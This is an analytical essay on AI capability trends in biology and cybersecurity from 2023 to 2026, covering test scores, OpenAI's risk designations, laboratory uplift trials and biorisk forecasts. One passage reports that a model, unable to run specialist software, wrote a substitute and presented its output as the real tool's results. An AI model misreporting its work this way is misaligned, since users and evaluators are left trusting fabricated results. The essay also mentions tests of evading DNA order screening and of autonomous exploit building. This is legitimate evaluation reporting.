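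The two rows in which ChatGPT agent did worse are no more reliable. While SecureBio was running those tests, the product seemed to change, and it began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of carrying out long chains of searches. How it would have scored without that change is unknown.

In the row on published protocols, a version of o3 with browsing and without refusals scored 43% in April, just above the median expert's 42%. By July OpenAI had done more to stop models from finding the answers online. With that better measurement, o3's score fell back below the median, three months after the higher score was made public.

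OpenAI's cybersecurity tests are a useful comparison because the verdict there did not change. ChatGPT agent did about as well as o3 and stayed below High. A month later, a smaller version of GPT-5 became the first model to complete a simulated attack on an online retailer with only hints to help it. This was a clear advance, but OpenAI still did not rate the model High. In biology, the verdict had changed while most scores stayed flat.

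### What evaluators saw in ChatGPT agent

The case for a real change in July rests mainly on reports from people who used the model. Eight members of SecureBio's AI group tested a version without refusals. They found it roughly level with o3 on tasks where retrieving and comparing many sources doesn't help much, and better on tasks where it does. They thought this gave the model some qualitatively new capabilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

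Two of SecureBio's virologists spent about ten hours probing the model. They found that its citations and links were more accurate than those of earlier models, which made it easier to reach information in obscure publications. It could also handle a complicated request with several linked parts in a single exchange. On one long task, it got past an error that had usually stopped earlier models, though it only partly succeeded. On another, it couldn't get the specialist software to run, so it wrote a substitute and presented the substitute's output as the real tool's results. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same.

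The seven outside experts OpenAI recruited gave the model an average success rate of about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried. The model came close to a specialist's level on knowledge questions and did worse on tasks that required it to act.

The experts saw substantial potential uplift, particularly for graduate students and researchers moving between fields, who already had laboratory experience and judgement. The threshold, however, was defined by help for novices. The experts thought an inexperienced user would still need practical skills, and that the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months, though they did worry about a resourceful novice who persisted. OpenAI reported no human trial that could settle the matter, so the verdict on novices depended on the experts' opinions.

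OpenAI was open about the gap and described the improvement over earlier models as incremental. *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, is unusual among the press coverage in reporting the scores, which it describes as mixed. It also quotes OpenAI's Boaz Barak, who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. His argument holds without a jump in the scores, as long as there is a serious possibility of harm and safeguards are ready to use.

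### GPT-5 and the models around it

GPT-5 is the clearer case because it did not show even the narrow gain. It averaged 47.3%, against 47.7% for o3, on the five tests for which SecureBio published scores (the four whole tests in the table and a text-only version of the Virology Capabilities Test). The two models also performed similarly on SecureBio's long evaluations, in which a model works through a task with tools. GPT-5 was slightly weaker on two of them, slightly stronger on one and nearly identical on another.

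These small gaps are hard to interpret, since versions of the same model differ by more. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the released o3 scored 58.3% and the released GPT-5 scored 53.7%, a gap of less than five points. The versions without refusals scored 46.0% and 42.9%, about 12 and 11 points lower. One would expect the versions without refusals to do at least as well, and OpenAI doesn't explain why they did worse.

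OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 "remains on the cusp" of the threshold and that it was treating the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for future updates. It did not claim a rise in capability. It had used the same phrase, "on the cusp", for models before o3, for o3 itself and in its explanation of ChatGPT agent, although its verdict changed from no to yes across these models.

SecureBio's results also included Grok 4, which xAI released in July. On the four tests for which all three models have scores, Grok 4 averaged 46.6%, GPT-5 48.8% and o3 49.1%, so their measured knowledge of biology was nearly the same. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High and o3 as below High. Transformer reported that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing any safety information, although an adviser to the company said it had run tests. A reader who saw only the public verdicts would have thought the three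 models differed a great deal.

### Whether o3 should have come first

If the scores barely changed, OpenAI may have made its designation too late, and the step may belong in April or earlier. This is the view of AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman that tracks the safety practices of AI companies. In *ChatGPT Agent*, AI Lab Watch agrees that the new model might be dangerous and finds that it performed similarly to o3. It also says that OpenAI had never ruled out the danger in its earlier models. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions within their own specialties, and the company had not explained why it thought such a model gave novices no meaningful help.

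A month before ChatGPT agent came out, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain why results that look strong should count as evidence of safety. Epoch AI looked at documents from the same period and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not given clear risk thresholds for their individual tests. Without those thresholds, an outsider can see that o3 beat most specialists but can't tell whether that result should have led to a "yes" verdict.

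The objection shows that OpenAI used two different rules. In April it asked whether o3 had reached High and answered no. In July it asked, in effect, whether it could still be confident that a similar model had not reached High. If it had asked the second question in April, o3 would very probably have been the first model it treated as High. The objection doesn't show that o3 was over the threshold. Epoch AI's judgement on Opus 4, that high scores on question sets leave the danger plausible but unproven, applies to o3 too.

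OpenAI had already said publicly that it expected upcoming models to reach High, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on 18 June. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported the same day that Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI expected some of o3's successors to reach that level. OpenAI acknowledged that its assessments rested on assumptions that are hard to test and could not definitively predict real-world misuse, but said it wanted to prepare early because of the stakes.

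By June, OpenAI was also already running early versions of the safeguards on o3 and other models below the threshold. These included monitors for suspicious biology requests, automatic blocking and human review. OpenAI said that operating them had helped it improve the technical systems and fix problems in its review process. It therefore strengthened its safeguards in stages during 2025, and the July announcement made the change look more abrupt than it was.

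### What moved in OpenAI's case

For ChatGPT agent, a small part of the step showed up in the scores. The model was better at finding and combining published information, and its testers thought this would help an attacker. On other tests it matched o3 or scored below it, though the tests where it scored lower may have gone wrong. The gains appeared where the browsing tools mattered, which supports the view that new tools can bring new abilities, on a modest scale. The scores don't support the impression that the model could do things in July that no OpenAI model had come close to doing in April.

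The change of rule had a larger effect, because OpenAI applied the High safeguards to a model it could not show had reached High. OpenAI explained that several minor gains can together carry a model over a threshold. That is a sound reason to act at some point during a gradual rise, but not a reason to choose July in particular.

OpenAI said it designated GPT-5 because it was ready to do so. The scores had no measurable effect on the decision. The company already had working safeguards and expected that later versions of the model might be more capable.

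By 2026 OpenAI was using firmer language about at least one model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with further training in biology. It wrote that the model's test results "met our threshold for High capability". It made no such statement with either designation in 2025. Because GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is a specialised model, the later verdict doesn't establish when OpenAI's general models crossed the threshold, or whether they had by then.

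## What test scores show from 2023 to 2026

The 2025 designations came two months apart, and scores from one spring and summer cover too short a period to show whether growth is smooth. Judging that requires giving the same test to many models over several years. SecureBio has more than three years of such results in biology, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Epoch AI have similar records in cybersecurity. Biology scores have climbed fairly evenly, while hacking scores have climbed faster and have at times departed from their trend.

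### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test to measure the kind of help a virologist gets from an experienced colleague when an experiment fails. Each of its 322 questions describes a laboratory problem and asks what went wrong or what to do next, and 221 include an image. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited them, and SecureBio removed any question that a non-expert could answer with a web search.

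For the expert baseline, SecureBio gave each virologist only questions from their stated areas of expertise. The experts still averaged 22.1%. SecureBio's explanation is that each answer represents a consensus of several virologists, which a single specialist often misses. Models are trained on the writing of many specialists, so they match the consensus more often.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk by a SecureBio staff member (Cai, 2025), reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, matched the median virologist. The table gives SecureBio's scores for later models and OpenAI's biology verdict on each of its own.

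| Model | Release | Score | OpenAI's biology verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | October 2024 | 33.6% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 37.6% | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | below High |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 41.4% | treated as High |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | treated as High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% | High |
| GPT-6 Astra | autumn 2026 | about 58% | High |
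| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | about 61% | High |

Anthropic's ASL-3 announcement in May 2025 and OpenAI's designation of ChatGPT agent in July both came between the releases of o3 and GPT-5, when the score did not rise. Models had passed the median expert 15 months before Anthropic's announcement. Since GPT-5, the score has risen by almost 20 points, but OpenAI's biology verdict has not changed.

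The score rose about 17 points in the 19 months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, or 11 points a year. From GPT-5 onwards, it rose about 16 points a year. Between February 2024 and o3, the rate was probably closer to 20 points a year, if Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about as well as the experts.

A straight line fitted to the six OpenAI scores rises 12 points a year. Every model scores within about three and a half points of the line, which is three or four months of progress at that rate. Six scores from one company are weak evidence for the shape of a trend, but a jump as large as the 36-point one in the six-model example would be obvious.

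### Whether the scores are comparable

The scores come from several publications, and SecureBio's figures vary slightly between them. It scored o3 at 43.8% in April 2025, but the results OpenAI published with GPT-5 that August gave 42.0%. The expert baseline appears as 22.1%, 22.6% and 21.6%. These differences matter little over 19 months, since starting from 42.0% would raise the yearly gain only from 11 points to 12, but they matter when comparing neighbouring models. SecureBio tested four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards, and their scores ranged from about 59% to 62%, a spread as wide as the model's three-point lead over GPT-6 Astra.

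The 61% score is also refusal-corrected, meaning it leaves out questions the model declined to answer. GPT-5.5 refused none of the virology questions, so the correction doesn't change its score.

Another weakness of a series this long is that models may learn to exploit quirks in the questions. SecureBio's updated version, VCT-v2, is harder to solve by shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on that version too, again roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra, so shortcuts probably don't explain the latest gain.

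Scores that companies report for their own models don't belong on this curve. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers use different variants of the test. For example, Anthropic reported 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, five points above SecureBio's score for GPT-5.5 from the same month. A chart with both scores would show a jump, but readers couldn't tell whether it came from the model or the set-up.

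SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, after at least ten runs. A margin that small can only describe how much the score would move if the model took the same 322 questions again. By the margin formula used earlier, a different set of 322 questions could move it by about five points. Comparisons between models on the same questions are therefore much more precise than estimates of how much virology a model knows.

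Strict marking, the subject of the dispute over emergent abilities, could also exaggerate the rise, because a model gets no credit for a partly correct answer. Suppose each question had five statements and the model judged each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others. Its score would be p⁵, so a rise from 43.8% to 61% would mean that p rose from 0.85 to 0.91. Accuracy on single statements would have risen by only six points while the score rose by 17, but both would have risen gradually.

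### Other biology tests

SecureBio has three more question sets. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers laboratory work on the pathogens that a panel of experts considered most open to misuse, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers general laboratory methods. World-Class Biology has 96 open-ended questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Experts score under 15% on it, according to *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, a post by SecureBio's Ben Mueller.

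| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4% | 52.0% | about 54% | up about 3 points |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 64.7% | no record | up modestly |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 56.2% | about 60% | down |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 53.2% | 68% | down |

Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, all four scores rose by 6 to 11 points in about eight months. There was no comparable rise between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, where SecureBio saw mixed changes and no step change. GPT-6.2 Astra also did slightly worse on a long task about getting around the checks that DNA sellers run on orders, scoring 69.8% against GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. On a test in which an agent rebuilds published biological AI tools from the scientific papers, GPT-6.2 Astra recovered 78% to 107% of the original tools' performance, depending on the tool.

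The most abrupt change SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra was in its refusals. With OpenAI's separate biology filters off, an early version declined only 2.1% of the requests on the DNA-screening task, whereas earlier pre-release models had declined all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that declined every request. Every version with the full safeguards had refused throughout. The help a user can get from a model may therefore change greatly within weeks while its knowledge stays the same.

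The largest rise in the table is the 15 points on World-Class Biology between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and much of it is doubtful. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* puts the gain at about nine points. That implies GPT-5.5 scored about 59%, but SecureBio had published a score of 53.2% in April. About six of the 15 points therefore come from the difference between these two scores for GPT-5.5. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had already scored 63.2% on the questions it answered, but it refused to answer about 16% of the full set.

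### The Bio Capabilities Index

Scores on four tests are hard to interpret together when they move in different directions, so SecureBio combines its tests into a single number, the Bio Capabilities Index. SecureBio runs each test with the same settings for every model, and its public dashboard covers nine companies and over a dozen measures. The index's method comes from the general index described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which is based on a technique exam boards use to compare students who took different exam papers.

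The method gives each model a capability, and each test a difficulty and a slope. It then looks for the values that best reproduce all the scores at once, using this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The test's slope sets how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch AI's calculation uses only the scores, with no assumptions about release dates or companies, so the method itself doesn't smooth the curve over time.

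Epoch AI compares two general tests of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. On ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope, a model goes from 20% to 80% by gaining about 13 points on Epoch AI's general index. On WeirdML it needs about 35. Epoch AI found that the best models have gained 14 points a year on this index since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that pace, going from 20% to 80% would take about 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML, so the same steady progress could look much more sudden on ARC-AGI.

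SecureBio reported in its article on a possible "Bio Mythos" moment that scores on its index rise clearly from one generation of models to the next. Some newer models score below older ones from the same family, which SecureBio attributes to added safeguards that make models refuse risky questions. The overall trend rises even when refusals count against a model.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on how to chart AI progress, argues that no measure of capability has equal units in the way that degrees Celsius do. If your chance of beating someone on a maths test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, that doesn't mean you gained the same amount of mathematical ability each time. A curve that is straight on one scale may therefore bend on another. "Steady growth" on SecureBio's index means steady according to the index's formula, which is a reasonable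 convention rather than a fact about biology.

### How cybersecurity compares

By February 2026, the length of hacking task that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months on AISI's tests, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The Decoder reports that a longer series by the research firm Lyptus, which tested models with the help of ten professional security experts, found a doubling every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Growth therefore sped up from slightly more than doubling each year to roughly quadrupling.

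The trend since 2024 doesn't depend much on any one model. When AISI left out models one at a time, its pre-Mythos Preview doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The acceleration around 2024 also matches Epoch AI's general index, which had risen by only six points a year for models without the reasoning step. Growth looks to have changed slope and then continued steadily at a faster rate.

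Hours that double every few months make a much steeper chart than percentages that rise by 12 points a year, but the comparison is misleading because only percentages have an upper limit. A fairer comparison is how far models stray from the trend on each test. On the virology test, the OpenAI models strayed by at most three or four months of progress. On Epoch AI's index of hacking tests, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. These two figures aren't fully comparable, because Epoch AI's interval was wide and the virology trend line was fitted to the same models it is used to judge.

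Results from autumn 2026 show a stronger contrast. After Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step network attack in April, AISI built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

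The test conditions favoured the models. Their cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra came out only a few months apart. They differ by about four points on the virology test, but on Zero Energy one never succeeded and the other always did. Some of that difference, but not all of it, arises because an attack is a long chain of steps. On a chain of 32 equally hard steps, raising the success rate for the whole chain from 10% to 80% would still require a large, tenfold cut in the failure rate per step, from about 7% to 0.7%.

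*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, also reports a "sharp increase" in capability, and describes how the model found an unknown flaw in a widely used database system and built a working attack on it. OpenAI had placed Astra at its Critical level in cybersecurity on 1 September, judging that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Here the verdict and the measurements changed at about the same time, unlike in biology in 2025.

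### Jumps and plateaus that come from the tests

Saturation is the most common cause of a false plateau. Epoch AI says tests tend to saturate within one to three years. By June 2025, two of the three published biology tests that companies used most were largely saturated, and Epoch AI named the Virology Capabilities Test as the exception. Six months later, Cai described many biology tests as "pretty much saturated". Scores on the virology test rose by nearly 20 points after August 2025, but a chart of the saturated tests would make AI progress in biology appear to have stopped that year.

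Percentage scores flatten well before they reach the maximum. On a test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, the formula gives scores of 38%, 62%, 82%, 92% and 97% for five models whose ability starts at 145 and rises ten index points with each release. Ability grows steadily, but the gain in score shrinks from 24 percentage points to five. This has affected the virology scores only slightly so far, because the curve is nearly straight between 40% and 60%. It will start to bend as models approach 80%.

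A test's true maximum may also be lower than 100%. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers, so models may have lost some marks on the virology test because of mistakes in the answer key. Epoch AI assumes that a model can score at most about 65% on ExploitGym, the set of 898 known flaws, because many of the flaws don't allow the kind of attack the test requires. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, which is 17% of the full set but 27% of the number Epoch AI assumes is achievable.

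Refusals can create false jumps in either direction. Suppose two models would each answer half the questions on a test correctly, but one refuses 35% of them. If the tester counts refusals as wrong answers and the refused questions are typical, that model scores about 33% and the other 50%, though their ability is the same. Leaving refusals out can make the score too high, since the model may refuse the questions it finds hardest. On a 100-question test, if it would have answered only ten of the 35 refused questions correctly, it would score 40 out of 65, or 62%.

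Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the human pathogen questions and over half of the molecular biology ones, yet it scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. A chart corrected for refusals would show ability falling from Opus 4 to GPT-5.5, while one that counted refusals as wrong would show a steep rise. Neither chart is very useful for comparing models that refuse this much.

Testers also change their tests. OpenAI used one set-up for its hacking challenges up to o3 and a rebuilt one from GPT-5 onwards, so Epoch AI treats the results as two separate tests. Combining them would confuse the effect of the new set-up with differences between the models, and the change came in the same summer as the 2025 verdicts. AISI avoids this problem in its historical comparisons by using only the 70 of its 96 tasks that it has also given to older models.

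New tests also create false jumps. When models saturate an old test, evaluators write a harder one, just beyond what current models can do. Older models all score near zero on it, and ordinary progress then takes the next few models through the range where scores rise fastest. Zero Energy is such a test, which is a reason to give its result less weight than the step from never to always suggests, though Irregular's findings don't depend on that result.

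Finally, a tester can raise scores by allowing more tools or a larger computing budget. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models from August 2024 to February 2026, found that performance rose steadily each time the computing budget was multiplied and did not level off. A tester who gave each new model ten times the budget of the last would therefore see scores jump even if the models were equally good. AISI avoids this by keeping the budget fixed when it measures its trend. SecureBio similarly specifies that GPT-5.6 Sol's virology score of 54% is for the model without Codex, OpenAI's software for running a model as an agent.

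None of these effects explains why the virology score stayed flat between April and August 2025. Both models were far below the maximum score, and SecureBio graded both. Either OpenAI made little progress in virology during those months or o3 was unusually good at it for its time.

### How far open-weight models trail

The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in these series are all closed, meaning people can use them only through the developer, who can monitor use and add filters. Open-weight models lack these protections, so it matters how soon they reach the same scores. A lag in months is easier to trust than a gap in points, because it doesn't assume that every point represents the same gain in capability. The lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open model that matches its score.

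AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured this lag for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On AISI's short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

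Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the newer GLM-5.3's lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months as of October 2026. On Epoch's index of general ability, the average lag was about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The estimates use different tests, so they don't show whether open models are catching up.

If closed models improve smoothly, the lag gives a fair forecast of when open models will reach any level, but a jump makes that forecast less reliable. AISI called the gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest it had seen since it began testing, and warned that its measured lag did not predict whether open models would repeat them. Epoch AI partly answered that question in October 2026, when it reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for six releases and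 at roughly $1,000 each. Building attacks on known flaws was the skill that had most clearly set Mythos Preview apart six months earlier.

AISI's results apply only to hacking. If open models trailed by the same four to seven months in virology, they would be about four to seven points behind on SecureBio's test and would match GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% between March and June 2027. From then on, filters on closed models would no longer control who gets help at that level.

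## Whether higher scores mean more danger

Virology scores rose fairly evenly from 2024 to 2026, but uplift and risk may not have followed the same pattern. To find out, researchers have to test people as well as models, and they have seldom done so.

### Steady scores and sudden uplift

Take the steady series of six models and add two more, so that scores rise from 20 to 90 in steps of ten. Suppose that 5% of novices could finish a piece of laboratory work using only the internet, and that even perfect advice would get only half of them through, because the others lack the manual skill. In between, suppose that the share who finish follows an S-shaped curve:

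share who finish = 5% + 45% × 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2 × (score − 60)))

Uplift is that share divided by 5%.

| Score | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices who finish | 5.0% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 10.4% | 27.5% | 44.6% | 49.2% | 49.9% |
| Uplift | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 5.5 | 8.9 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Going from 30 to 40 on the test adds less than one percentage point to the share of novices who finish. Going from 50 to 60 adds 17 percentage points, and going from 80 to 90 adds less than one. If scores rose steadily, a chart of uplift would be nearly flat, then steep, then nearly flat again.

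Real uplift could plausibly behave like this. As long as a model gets one crucial step wrong, better advice on the other steps helps hardly anyone, as in the ten-step calculation. Once its advice is reliable throughout, the remaining failures come from poor manual skill or missing equipment, which better advice can't fix.

The midpoint of 60 is invented, and the estimated uplift depends heavily on it. If the midpoint were 90, a model scoring 70 would give an uplift of 1.2 instead of 8.9, even though its test score would be the same. Only trials with people can show where uplift starts to rise steeply.

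### The laboratory trial of 2025

Most studies of uplift have graded written work, as Anthropic did in its planning trial. The nonprofit Active Site instead put novices in a laboratory for eight weeks and checked what they produced. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind.

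The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. Those models included Claude Opus 4 and o3, and GPT-5 was added when OpenAI released it in August. Everyone took a four-hour class in using language models but received no training in laboratory technique.

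Participants attempted five tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included useless ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff assessing the samples did not know which group each came from.

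The preregistered main outcome was finishing the three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group.

Such low success rates make the result hard to interpret. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is still evidence against a very large effect, because a standard 95% range for the difference runs from about ten percentage points in the internet group's favour to about seven in the AI group's.

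Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was about an 86% probability that it helped at all. They chose this analysis after the main result, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test would be.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its largest advantage was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but met it among participants who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%).

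Hong and colleagues also split the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The share was larger in the AI group for 21 of the steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries forward. Still, the graded record showed a small and fairly consistent benefit from AI that the pass/fail outcome for the same people did not.

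### Bad advice and unskilled hands

A common explanation for the result is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by doing and can't easily get from text. Participants' opinions support this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and the AI group became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that the models were helping them.

The cell task counts against this explanation. The researchers expected novices to struggle with it because it requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, but more than half of the internet group succeeded. Assembling DNA proved much harder, and its first step, deciding which fragments to join and by what method, needs no manual skill.

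*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, looked at how the AI group made that decision. Sixty of the 77 had requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several fragments, only some of which were right. According to their notebooks, 27 people used the wrong fragments in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did.

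The success rate at the bench was 21% counting from 56 people, and 41% counting from the 29 who chose the right fragments. If all 60 had started with the right plan and then succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since people who chose the right fragments may also have been more careful workers. Still, some of the failures that looked like a lack of manual skill came from a model's wrong answer or from a poor question put to a model.

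Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and that the mid-2025 models did much worse with badly written prompts. Better models should therefore lead fairly directly to more novices succeeding at this step.

### Novices at a computer

Results are very different when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of tests to people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, allowing up to 13 hours for the most involved. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written questions over two months, alternating between language models and the internet alone. Another 47 with technical training typically did one coding or long-form task each, with or without models.

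Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, the latter above the expert baseline.

Novices with models would usually have scored higher by submitting the model's answers unchanged. SecureBio scored o3, one of the models they could use, at 43.8% on the same virology test. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, while novices with models scored 25.3%. A model can therefore score well above a novice using it, and the gap may shrink as people learn to use the tools, even if the models stay the same.

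Models did not help on one long virology task, where the internet group averaged 58% and the AI group 53%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which left little for a model to find. The written results also come from only ten people, a few of whom came across test questions posted online.

Novices in the two studies had access to overlapping sets of models from mid-2025, including o3, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those models roughly tripled novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks but raised their success in the lab by perhaps 40%, if at all. No single curve relates scores to uplift, because different parts of an attacker's work may be at different points on their own curves.

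### One date on the curve

The laboratory result comes from models that are now well out of date, a problem Anthropic has noted with such studies. The Active Site trial ended on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026. A co-author writing for METR (2026) counted four frontier models launched during the trial. OpenAI's best score on the virology test has since risen by about 17 points. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described laboratory trials with more advanced models as future work.

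Uplift in the laboratory is therefore known at only one date, and a second trial would not show whether it grew gradually or suddenly. In the eight-model example, researchers who ran trials of only the third and seventh models would report uplifts of 1.2 and 9.8. The increase would look sudden, but readers could not tell whether it came with one release or built up over four.

The size of the trials adds another cut-off. Suppose researchers tested every model in the example with about 76 people in each group. They would probably miss the fourth model's effect (10.4% finishing against 5%) and almost certainly detect the fifth's (27.5%). They would report "no significant effect" four times and then "significant effect", which has the same faults as the companies' verdicts. Publishing the estimated uplift and its range each time would avoid this.

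The METR post proposes running such trials about twice a year at first and more often later, alongside quick tests of each new model. The first trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run, though the post argues that experienced teams could work faster and that adding another model to an existing trial is easy. The proposal covers only releases that a developer can partly reverse, which rules out open-weight models.

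### From capability to risk

Even a perfect uplift curve would not show how likely an attack is. Researchers have tried to address this by asking experts to estimate the yearly risk of a large epidemic with and without a particular AI capability.

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, published the largest such survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues). It asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) about a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a second survey, which asked 77 forecasters how results from the Active Site trial and possible repeats would change their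 estimates. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models attacks by individuals or very small groups.

| Source | Yearly risk at baseline | Capability assumed | Yearly risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | 0.3% | AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| Williams and colleagues | 0.3% | half of non-experts can make influenza virus with AI | 1.25% |
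| Parry and colleagues | 0.3% | 25% of a trial's AI group finish the core tasks | 0.7% |
| Parry and colleagues | 0.3% | 50% finish them | 1.3% |
| Righetti | 0.15% | ten percentage points more science and engineering graduates can make influenza virus, and AI helps plan attacks | 1.0% |

Most participants expected AI to match the best virologists, as in the first row, only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3 had already done so by April 2025. Read literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk had multiplied by five by then. But they may have pictured a far more capable AI than o3, one that would beat virologists on a test because it could also guide people through laboratory work. The Active Site trial supports this interpretation, because its participants had o3 and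 barely benefited. So does the second survey, in which different forecasters, asked after o3's result was known, still gave a median baseline of 0.3%.

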